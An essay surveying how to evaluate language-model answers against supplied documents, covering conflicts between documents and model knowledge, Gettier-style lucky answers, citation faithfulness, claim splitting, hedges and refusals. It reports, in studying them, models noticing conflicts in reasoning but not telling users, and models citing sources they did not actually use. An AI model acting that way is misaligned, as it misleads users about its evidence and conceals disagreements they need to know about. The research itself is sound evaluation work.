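Suppose a document is right 90% of the time. If the model is right about the opening years of famous bridges 95% of the time, then when they disagree, the model is about twice as likely as the document to be right (0.095 against 0.045). If the model guesses a shop's refund period correctly 30% of the time, the document is 21 times as likely as the model to be right when they disagree (0.63 against 0.03). For private or recent information, following the document is therefore usually correct.

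Following a document even where it is wrong is also the right policy when the task is about the document itself. A translator, for example, shouldn't quietly correct a wrong date. Models already do well at such tasks. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into sentences, and the main judge model rated their handling of false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than their handling of true data. With a different judge model, the gap was three to four times as large, which is still small.

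One argument for letting a model correct a document is that a user who wants the facts gains nothing when the model has the correct answer, 1932, stored but repeats the document's misprint. False documents can also affect what the model says next. In a case study in *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence changed the advice that GPT-5 went on to give. Letting models override documents can leave their accuracy with unedited documents about the same, as it did on average for the seven systems in the RAG-Stress trivia test.

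The wording of the instruction matters, though. Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from it or decline. For the earlier events, this instruction raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%. A well-written falsehood is relevant and coherent, so it can pass such a check. The instruction also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined more often.

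A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge worked much better. With it, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost with the checking prompt, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. However, a model can correct a false passage only if it has a correct answer to replace it with. For later events, Lai and Huang tested this prompt only on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, which still adopted 75.2% of the false answers.

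A model that reports a conflict doesn't have to settle it. The user may know that the note is an old draft, or that the shop changed its policy last week. Reporting also lets somebody fix the misprint, which a silent correction would leave for the next reader.

The main obstacle is that models often don't report the conflict. In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of responses mentioned it. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, noted it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so part of the problem is that models detect the conflict but don't disclose it. When Luo and colleagues asked for practical work with a false document, such as updating a hospital protocol, the models flagged nearly all of the most absurd documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a user is least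 likely to catch.

Asking models to report conflicts can also make them less accurate when there are none. Ming and colleagues joined pairs of texts that gave different answers and told models to reply "conflict" when the texts disagreed. The GPT-4 models did so about 89% of the time. But on ordinary texts without conflicts, the same instruction reduced the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 90% to 85% and that of GPT-4o from 85% to 83%.

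When a person asks a factual question, the best default is probably to report the conflict and give the model's best answer. A program that extracts one number from each invoice has little use for a paragraph about a disagreement, so there it makes more sense to follow the document and log the conflict separately. Silent correction is the hardest policy to defend, because the user can't tell that the model hasn't followed the document.

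### How attribution changes the category

An answer that reports a conflict has to separate what is written in the document from what is true, and its wording can change its category. Suppose again that the note about the Sydney Harbour Bridge contains the misprint 1930.

| Answer | Is it supported? | Is it true? | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It opened in 1930" | yes | no | justified-false |
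| "The note gives 1930" | yes | yes | justified-true |
| "The note gives 1930, but it opened in 1932" | only the first half | yes | unjustified-true |
| "According to the note, it opened in 1932" | no | no | unjustified-false |

The first two answers draw on the same text and contain the same year, but the second makes a claim about the note instead of the bridge. The last answer contains the right year but is false because it attributes that year to the note, which doesn't give it.

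A claim of the form "the note states c" is true exactly when the note states c, and the note supports the claim under the same condition. Such a claim can therefore never be justified-false or unjustified-true. A model could avoid every justified-false answer by starting each sentence with "according to the note", without getting better at telling users when the bridge opened.

An evaluator can prevent this by also checking whether the attributed claim is true. "The note gives 1930" would then be scored as reporting the note accurately but failing to give the correct year. The third answer in the table reports the note accurately and gives the correct year. It is the most useful of the four, but it fails the support check because the note doesn't contain 1932. Rewarding only supported answers would therefore train a model to leave the correction out.

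A link or footnote alone isn't enough for attribution. Luo and colleagues require that a reader can tell which claims come from the document and which from the model. Google's overview linked to the fan wiki but still described the *Encanto* sequel as a real film.

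## Answers that are supported and true only by luck

An answer can be both supported and true by luck. Suppose a clerk writes a note about a different bridge, which also opened in 1932, and files it by mistake under "Sydney Harbour Bridge". A model that reads the note and answers "1932" gives a justified-true answer, because the note supports the year and the year is right. But if the other bridge had opened in 1931, the model would have answered "1931".

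Philosophers' main objection to the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief is that it counts this kind of accident as knowledge. The analysis requires justification to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

### Gettier's objection

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that truth, belief and justification together aren't enough for knowledge. He made two assumptions. A person can be justified in believing something false, and a person who correctly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion too. One of his two cases goes like this:

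1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.
2. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
3. In fact Smith will get the job. He also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know it.

Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has strong evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because he counted the coins in Jones's pocket, and the coins in his own pocket are what make the conclusion true.

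Both of Gettier's assumptions hold in the four-way scheme, because it has a category for answers that are justified but false and it lets a reader draw ordinary conclusions from a text. Cases like Gettier's are therefore easy to build for a model.

| What the model receives | Its answer | Why the answer is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A note about another bridge, filed under "Sydney Harbour Bridge" | The bridge opened in 1932 | Both bridges opened in the same year |
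| An old policy page with a refund period of 30 days | The refund period is 30 days | The shop changed the period to 60 days and later changed it back |
| A report of 45,000 adult and 15,000 child visitors to a museum, when the real numbers were 40,000 and 20,000 | The museum had 60,000 visitors | Two unrelated counting errors cancel out |

All three answers are justified-true. The old policy page resembles the stopped clock in Bertrand Russell's example. A person who looks at the clock when it happens to be right gets a true belief about the time, but not knowledge.

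The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's general recipe for such cases, which is to take a justified false belief and change the facts so that it is true by luck. This suggests that a system with many justified-false answers will also have some lucky justified-true ones. Suppose a share w of the documents give a value unrelated to the facts, picked at random with equal probability from m possible values. Then a share w/m of the answers will be true by luck and w(m − 1)/m will be false, or one lucky answer for every m − 1 false ones.

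An evaluator who finds that 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions are justified but false should therefore suspect that another 5% are true by luck. If the answers are years spread evenly over a century, that second figure falls to about 0.05%. The formula gives only a rough estimate because real errors aren't this random. A misprint, for example, is never the right value.

### Support and use

A text can also support an answer that it played no part in producing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighborhood is dangerous, then concludes that it is dangerous from seeing a black cat cross the street. She has good reason to believe it, which philosophers call propositional justification. But she doesn't believe it for that reason, so she lacks doxastic justification. The four-way scheme checks only for something like propositional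 justification.

A model is in Ingrid's position if it recalls 1932 from training and cites a correct note that also gives 1932. The answer needn't be true only by luck, since the model's recall may be very reliable. But the citation misleads readers about where the answer came from.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model used the document to produce the answer. If the model didn't, the citation is what they call "post-rationalization". A model that chooses citations by matching words might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife,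 which would be neither correct nor faithful.

An evaluator can test whether a model used the note about the bridge by changing the year in the note to 1930 and asking again. A model that recalled the year will probably still answer "1932".

Whether a model took its answer from the source it cites or recalled it from memory hardly matters to a reader who checks the source, because the source supports the answer either way. The difference does matter for predicting the system's later answers. For example, an assistant that recalls a shop's refund period and cites the policy page without relying on it will seem reliable until the shop changes its policy, when it may give the old period and cite the updated page.

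### How often models cite text they didn't use

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another document, and asked the same question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

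Those last two figures are probably too high as general estimates. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B and added a control in which they planted nothing. When the model had already cited a document for another sentence, it cited that document in 100% of the control cases, so a high rate with a planted phrase does not show that the phrase caused the citation. For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate was zero, and the planted phrase attracted the citation in 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of cases on four datasets.

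In one of these cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully overall, and one did slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements.

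Planting a phrase shows that a model chooses some citations by matching words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong one. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies this separation between answering and citing inside Llama 3.1 8B. It ran each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one, to find the components behind the model's citations. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes work on a model of this size as finding that shallow rules drive citation, in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

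Abbas and colleagues replaced a number, usually a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the model the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
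| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited passages for remembered claims about as often as for claims they took from the passages.

The rates depend on how the passage is edited. An early version of the test changed the text of a passage but not its title, so a model could still read the year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the rates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate also rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years off to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model that normally relies on the passages may reject an absurd date, and the test would then wrongly count its answer as recall.

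In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B output the altered number, the number it had stored, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. Current leading models are probably even better at detecting such edits, which would make the test harder to interpret.

Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without documents for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of those it still followed the altered passage. Asking the question without documents therefore can't replace the altered-passage test, because a model that can answer from memory often relies on the passage instead.

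Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying the remembered claims. They argue that this failure is inevitable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This holds for the original passages, where the note and the model's memory both give 1932. But they ran the checkers on the altered passages, which no longer contained the remembered number, so a good checker should have noticed the mismatch. The result is therefore as much evidence of weak checkers as of the limits of checking support.

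Law offers a similar test, because judgments are supposed to depend on the authority they name. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open-weight models to decide cases and name the governing authority, then swapped that authority for an unrelated one. The models named the right authority in 66.7–100% of responses. On European human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions, the verdict changed after the swap 30.0–76.7% of the time.

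An unchanged verdict isn't always a fault, since the same facts can violate two articles of a treaty. In a third test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent but left the surrounding text alone, and the verdict changed in at most 21.7% of cases. A careful lawyer might well choose the same answer from that text.

### Right results with wrong explanations

A model can also explain a good result incorrectly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) used mainly Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check, to tune software in repeated steps. At each step, the model read measurements, proposed a cause for the current performance, and chose a change.

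| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making compiled programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Choosing settings for training a small neural network | 60% | 90% |

If both rates in the first row cover the same steps, at least 31% of the steps succeeded with an explanation that didn't match. In one case the model recommended processing several numbers at once to reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor fails to find data in its fast cache memory. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the speed-up must have had another cause.

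Chacón Sartori calls these successes epistemic luck. The term seems too strong for a method that works 72% of the time. His own explanation is that training gave the model rules of thumb that work, while the measurements revealed little about the processor. If so, the model's choice of action is fairly reliable and only its explanation is wrong. The match between explanations and measurements is also a rough guide to causes, because a measurement can change by coincidence and a real cause may not show up in it. He puts the uncertainty in the match rates at 10 to 15 percentage points.

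In the neural network task, the models more often had the opposite problem, a correct explanation followed by an action that failed. In one step, a model correctly diagnosed unstable training, but its remedy increased the error on held-out data by 52%. Chacón Sartori concludes that understanding requires the action to succeed because the explanation is right.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, looked for faulty steps in reasoning about supplied passages. Annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 written chains of reasoning from ten models. They marked a step unfaithful if it contradicted the passages or added something that the passages did not support, either directly or by valid deduction. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The figure was 51.6% for questions that require combining facts from several passages and 47.3% for logic questions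 from exams.

These percentages don't show how often ordinary answers are lucky, because Pham and colleagues chose difficult chains on which judge models disagreed. Some unfaithful steps also stated true facts from outside the passages, and others may have made no difference to the answer. A written chain also doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Pham and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to the model's internal process from faithfulness to the context, and they measured only the second.

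A final answer that the passages support is justified-true when judged by itself, but the whole response is unjustified if we also count its unfaithful steps as claims.

### Attempts to exclude luck

Philosophers have proposed several further conditions to exclude Gettier's cases, and evaluators could adapt each of them for models.

An evaluator could reject any answer that depends on a false claim. This would rule out Smith's belief, which he infers from the false belief that Jones will get the job, and the museum total, which depends on two false figures. But it would miss luck that involves no reasoning. In one example, James looks at a field and sees a robot that looks exactly like a dog. He believes there is a dog in the field, which is true because a real dog is hidden there. James arguably formed this belief just by looking, without inferring it from anything false.

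The condition can also exclude too much. Suppose the museum's figures are wrong because a clerk recorded 5,000 children as adults. Both figures are false, but the total was bound to be right, and a model that adds them isn't relying on luck.

**A reliable process.** Alvin Goldman proposed judging a belief by whether the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. Evaluators can measure this, for example by asking the model about another hundred notes from the same archive, which makes it the most practical of the repairs. The standard objection is a case that Goldman published. Henry drives through a county full of fake barns that look real from the road, and he happens to look at the only real one. His eyesight is reliable, but his belief that he is seeing a barn still seems true only by luck.

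A model can be right by luck when it relies on a correctly labelled note in an archive where most notes are mislabelled. Reading labelled notes is generally reliable, but not in that archive, so whether the answer counts as supported depends on how broadly the evaluator describes the process.

**Low risk of error.** Duncan Pritchard suggests requiring that the risk of a false belief was low. Each answer in the table of lucky cases could easily have been false, so all three fail this condition, which is the intuitive result. The condition can still allow harmless luck, such as winning an encyclopedia in a raffle and learning from it.

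Deciding which possibilities are close enough to matter is difficult. In a case by Juan Comesaña, Judy gives party guests the right directions, but the host will move the party if she sees Michael. One guest almost came dressed as Michael, and would then have had a false belief about where the party was. Comesaña holds that this guest still knows where it is.

Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot may hit the target only because one gust of wind blows it off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot "apt" if it hits because of the archer's skill, and he holds that knowledge is apt belief. In the museum case, the model adds correctly, but its answer is true only because the errors cancel out.

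Henry's case is also a problem for this view, since he seems to recognize the real barn through skill. Sosa accepts that Henry knows it is a barn, which many philosophers find hard to believe. With models, it is also hard to find out what produced an answer. The best signal that Abbas and colleagues found mostly reflected what a model knew, and was too inaccurate for flagging citations.

**Adequate reasons.** In *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, Egré, Marty and Renne (2014) distinguish reasons that merely support a claim from "adequate" reasons, which support only true claims. The mislabelled note supports the year but is not an adequate reason for it. Egré, Marty and Renne acknowledge the objection that "adequate" may mean "good enough for knowledge", which would make the definition circular. Requiring adequate reasons would also leave the scheme with no justified-false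 answers, as would the factivity axiom that Šekrst rejected.

### Whether the model has to believe the answer

The traditional analysis also requires belief, and it isn't obvious what belief means for a language model. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to models. The last column applies each definition to a model that reads the mislabelled note and answers "1932".

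| Philosopher | When a model knows a claim | Does it know that the bridge opened in 1932? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crispin Sartwell | The claim is true, and the model believes it consistently | yes, if it is confident and consistent |
| Robert Nozick | The claim is true, the model believes it, and there is some rationale for it | yes, it can point to the note |
| Timothy Williamson | The claim is in the model's store of knowledge | unclear, because nobody has identified such a store |
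| Linda Zagzebski | The claim is true, and the model believes it purely out of an aim at truth | no, because careful reading isn't why the answer is true |
| J. L. Austin | The model believes the claim, and the belief leads to other correct and relevant predictions | probably not, if the note misleads it about the bridge in other ways |

Zagzebski's example is a judge who follows procedure perfectly but convicts the wrong man because the evidence is fabricated. If someone then secretly swaps the convicted man for the real killer, the judge sentences the right man, but not through good judgment. Austin's definition suggests that asking follow-up questions is an easy way to test for luck. A model relying on the mislabelled note, for example, would probably get the bridge's length wrong if asked.

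Sartwell thinks a belief must fit into a system of related beliefs, so a lucky guess doesn't count as one and knowledge needs no separate justification condition. Fierro and colleagues turn this into three requirements. The model must assign the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives, believe everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that contradicts it. A model that names Berlin as Germany's capital but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg" would fail.

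This would exclude many guesses, but not all. The HACK experiments showed that models can be confident in an answer even when they lack the relevant knowledge. An evaluator can also check only a few of a claim's infinitely many consequences, and even people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

Belief may not be necessary for knowledge. Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who thinks he is guessing when he correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert also gets most of the other history questions right, so Radford argues that he learned the date and knows it without believing it. Critics reply that Albert does believe the date without realizing it, or that he is too unsure to know it. A model that recalls an answer with low confidence is in a position similar to Albert's.

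The four-way scheme can avoid this dispute because it classifies only texts, so a sentence copied by a photocopier would get the same label. Chacón Sartori similarly applies words such as "grounded" to a model's output by measurable criteria, without claiming that the model has inner experience.

The objection is that "justified" is then too strong a word, because people ordinarily call an answer justified when somebody gave it for a good reason. If 90% of a model's answers are justified-true, some of those may still be recalled answers with a convenient citation, or answers from mislabelled notes. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the model relied on its documents or knows the answers, though a reader may take it that way.

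The objection to the word is right, but it doesn't affect the check. "Supported" would describe the same category with less risk of confusion. Before claiming that a model relied on a document, an evaluator should also change the document and ask the question again. To rule out lucky support, an evaluator has to check how the document came to contain the right answer.

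## Long answers, partial answers and refusals

An answer such as "1932" makes a single claim, so the answer gets the same category as the claim. Longer answers usually mix categories. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o questions with one short answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, and told it to reply in a paragraph. The paragraphs averaged 22 claims. To put such a paragraph in one of the four categories, an evaluator has to split it into claims, label each one and combine the labels.

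### Splitting an answer into claims

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. It is instructed to write each claim as a short sentence that makes sense by itself, because the checker sees the claims one at a time. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing the film.

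Models make few mistakes at this step. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people compared 410 claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated the answer, 13 needed more context, and three claims were missing.

Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the same text gets a different score when it is split into a different number of claims. For example, the answer "It is a steel arch bridge in Sydney that opened in 1930" gives the wrong year. One splitter might produce five claims (it is a bridge, it is steel, it is an arch, it is in Sydney, it opened in 1930), of which 80% are true. Another might produce two, one for the description and one for the year, of which 50% are true.

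### Three rules for combining the labels

Suppose a note gives the correct opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge but misprints its length as 1,194 metres instead of 1,149. A user asks when the bridge opened, and the model answers, "It opened in 1932, is 1,194 metres long and carries trains." The note doesn't mention trains.

| Claim | Supported? | True? | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It opened in 1932 | yes | yes | justified-true |
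| It is 1,194 metres long | yes | no | justified-false |
| It carries trains | no | yes | unjustified-true |

The category of the whole answer depends on the rule.

| Rule | Justified? | True? | Category of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every claim must pass | no | no | unjustified-false |
| At least 60% of claims must pass | yes (2 of 3) | yes (2 of 3) | justified-true |
| At least 75% of claims must pass | no | no | unjustified-false |
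| Only the main claim counts | yes | yes | justified-true |

The four-way scheme requires every claim in an answer to pass. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also fails an answer for a single ungrounded claim, but it exempts greetings, opinions and other sentences that need no evidence.

This rule can put an answer in a category that fits none of its claims. If the model had left out the year, its answer would contain one justified-false claim and one unjustified-true claim. The whole answer would be classified as unjustified-false, though neither claim is. An engineer who saw that label would suspect the search program or the model, when the faults are a misprint and a harmless addition.

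A share rule can cause the opposite error. With a cut-off of 50%, the same two-claim answer passes both checks and counts as justified-true, though again neither claim is justified-true. Both errors arise because the evaluator combines the truth labels and the support labels separately. Counting the claims in each category first avoids them.

The choice of rule makes a large difference in practice. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, audited 20 answers from a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. The retrieved passages supported 79% of the 195 claims, but 14 answers contained at least one claim that had no source in the passages or contradicted them. Only 30% of the answers would therefore pass a rule that requires every claim to be supported.

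### When only the main claim counts

A share rule treats all claims as equally important. Wanner and colleagues tested the effect of this by changing one key fact in each paragraph, such as replacing "Apache" with "Sioux" in an answer about Geronimo's tribe. They also removed the key fact in other versions. GPT-4o then labelled each claim by its importance to the question. The table shows the results for questions with a single answer.

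| Version of the answer | All claims supported | Vital claims supported | Answers with an unsupported vital claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 82.6% | 72.8% | 45.0% |
| Key fact removed | 82.8% | 72.2% | 42.2% |
| Key fact falsified | 76.6% | 48.7% | 89.5% |

Falsifying the one fact the user wanted lowered the ordinary score by only six percentage points. Counting only vital claims made the error much more visible, but it also flagged 45% of the original answers. None of the three measures detects a missing fact, because they check only the claims an answer makes.

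The rule also requires the answer to have a main claim. In answers to open requests such as a biography, GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital, and Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation.

### The effect of length

If each claim is true with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with n claims is entirely true with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, that is about 60% for ten claims and 36% for twenty. For 90% of twenty-claim answers to be entirely true, p would have to be about 0.995. A rule that every claim must pass therefore favours models that write less.

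The claims in an answer are probably not independent, though, because a model is much more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose that half of its answers are about familiar subjects and contain no errors, while in the other half each claim is true with probability 0.9. The average is still 95%, but more answers are entirely true than if the claims were independent.

| Claims in the answer | Independent errors | Errors only on unfamiliar subjects | Possible range |
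| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 50–95% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 0–95% |

The last column assumes only that each claim has a 95% chance of being true. The audit by Khoeurn and colleagues provides weak evidence that flaws cluster in some answers. About 18% of the claims were flawed, and if the flaws were independent, roughly three of the 20 answers should have had none, but six did. Twenty answers are too few to confirm clustering, and differences in answer length could also explain part of the gap.

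Zhao and colleagues tested whether errors within a GPT-4o biography depend on each other. An error was slightly more likely right after another error (a correlation of about 0.1), but the correlation disappeared at longer distances. Because they measured errors relative to each biography's own average, this correlation can't show whether some biographies are much worse than others.

The probability p also changes with length. The share of true claims fell from 94.5% in biographies of 100 words to 90.5% in those of 500. Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations:

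- Early errors might cause later ones. They put a false birth date in the first sentence and let the model continue, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before.
- A long text might make the next sentence harder to get right. However, a section about the person's career stayed about 92% accurate whether 100 or 400 words came before it.
- The model might run out of facts it knows well. When it wrote 400 words on one topic, such as early life or career, 86.0% of its claims were true, compared with 88.3% when it split the 400 words between the two topics.

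The evidence favours the last explanation. Twenty claims are therefore riskier than the formula suggests if p comes from short answers, but clustering makes them less risky.

### Incomplete and misleading answers

The easiest way to pass both checks is to claim very little. A model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this, but the reply gives no reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call such replies ineligible and count them as inaccurate if all three judge models agree. Counting them this way lowered models' scores by 1–5%.

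Other evaluators measure completeness separately. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes VeriScore as setting a target of K supported claims. If an answer has S supported claims out of A, its precision is P = S/A, its recall is R = min(S/K, 1), and its score is 2PR/(P + R). With K = 10, an answer consisting of one supported claim scores 0.18, while an answer with 9 supported claims out of 12 scores 0.82. But a fixed target makes little sense for a question whose answer is just a year. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares the answer with a list of relevant facts, weighted by importance.

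For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues require an answer to include the essential facts and contradict nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on coverage (67.7% against 59.9%) but avoided contradictions less often (58.8% against 64.7%). The two models were close on answers that met both requirements, at 46.9% for Gemini and 44.1% for GPT-5.

An omission can also mislead. Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days except on sale items. A customer asks about a coat bought in a sale, and the assistant replies, "Our policy allows refunds within 30 days." The reply is justified-true, but the customer will conclude that the coat qualifies. An evaluator can catch this by listing the exception as an essential fact, or by adding the implied claim "you can return the coat" and checking it. The second method requires the evaluator to judge what a reader would infer.

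Order can mislead as well. "She complained to the press. The company dismissed her" suggests a different story if the two sentences are reversed. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test built from texts like this, in which the individual claims are correct but the overall narrative is wrong. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues more generally that a flat list of yes-or-no checks can't express order, grouping or coverage.

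Irrelevant claims can be true and supported without being useful. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives them their own label, alongside "supported", "unverifiable" and "non-factual". But only "supported" claims count in an answer's favour, so an irrelevant true claim lowers the score as much as a false one.

### Hedged answers

If a model answers "probably 1932", an evaluator can ignore "probably" when checking truth, but not when checking support. A note that reads "it may have opened in 1932" might support the hedged answer, but it doesn't support an unhedged "1932".

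Ignoring the hedge also penalizes a cautious error as heavily as a confident one. One remedy is to have the model state a probability q and apply the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.49 at 70%.

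Some replies hedge by admitting that the evidence is missing and then offering related information, such as a figure for the wrong year. Khoeurn and colleagues asked ten questions that their reports couldn't answer, three times each. Their system hedged in 24 of the 30 replies and never simply refused. Its accuracy on these questions is 80% if hedges count as refusals and zero if they count as answers, so the researchers coded refusals, hedges and answers separately. Their coding was crude, since a reply with the standard refusal phrase counted as a refusal if it was under 400 characters and as a hedge if it was longer.

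When a reply states that no document answers the question, the judge in *GroUSE* (2024) also scores whether any related information in the reply is useful.

### Why refusals need a fifth category

The reply "I can't answer that" makes no claim about the bridge. If the scheme allowed an empty set of claims, this reply would be justified-true by default, because it contains no claim that is false or unsupported. A model that refused every question would have a perfect record, much as "No comment" is always truthful in TruthfulQA. A share rule also fails, because a reply with no claims requires dividing zero by zero. Evaluators therefore put refusals in a fifth category. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, also puts irrelevant replies in this category.

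The fifth category doesn't show whether the model was right to refuse. A simpler system that Khoeurn and colleagues tested refused all ten unanswerable questions every time, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. *RefusalBench* (2025) counts a refusal as correct only if the question is unanswerable and the model gives the right reason. According to *Eywa* (2026), one scoring program can wrongly give credit for refusing an answerable question when the expected answer doesn't appear word for word in the retrieved text. The paper's alternative score gives such refusals zero.

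"The note doesn't give the year" is different, because it makes a claim about the note. The claim is justified-true if the year is missing and unjustified-false if it is there. *RankJudge* (2026) instructs its judge to skip most claims of this kind because "absence is not verifiable at claim granularity". That is reasonable for a judge that looks for one supporting passage, since no single passage shows that something is absent. But anyone can check a short note for the year by reading all of it. Absence is much harder to establish in a large collection, and Khoeurn and colleagues concede that their searches don't prove their ten questions unanswerable.

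The simpler system's standard refusal, "this cannot be confirmed in the retrieved material", was also a claim about a text. When the system wrongly refused an answerable question, the search had usually missed at least some of the evidence that the annotators had marked, with only one exception per run. Many of these refusals were therefore probably true of the retrieved passages, even though the full collection contained the answer, and the way to fix them is to improve the search.

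### Eight categories instead of two

Some evaluators use more classes than "true" and "false". Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) define eight in *How Correct Is Your Answer?* and use them to label the 8,827 answers in CAP-Correctness. The table illustrates the classes with the question "Name three cities in Europe" and the reference answer "Paris, Rome and Berlin". The last three columns show how annotators classified three older models' answers to a range of exam questions, with about 1,000 answers per model.

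| Class | Example | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exact | Paris, Rome and Berlin | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Germany | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| alternative-correct | Madrid, Oslo and Vienna | 235 | 102 | 242 |
| overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Berlin, which are all capitals | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| partial | Paris and Rome | 37 | 251 | 73 |
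| overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Berlin and Tokyo | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| invalid | Tokyo, Lima and Cairo | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| contradictory | Europe has no cities | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The classes run roughly from best to worst, with the top three tied. The extra detail matters because how partial answers are counted can change which model leads. If they count as wrong, GPT-4o leads Qwen3-8B by 83% to 81%. If they count as correct, Qwen3-8B leads by 88% to 86%, and Gemini's score rises from 53% to 78%.

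The scheme gives each answer only one label, so "Paris and Tokyo", which is incomplete and contains an error, doesn't fit any class neatly. The classes are also based on comparing an answer with a reference answer, not with the supplied information, so they refine only the truth check. Crossing them with support would give sixteen categories, many of them nearly empty. GPT-4o, for example, already had only six answers in each of two classes.

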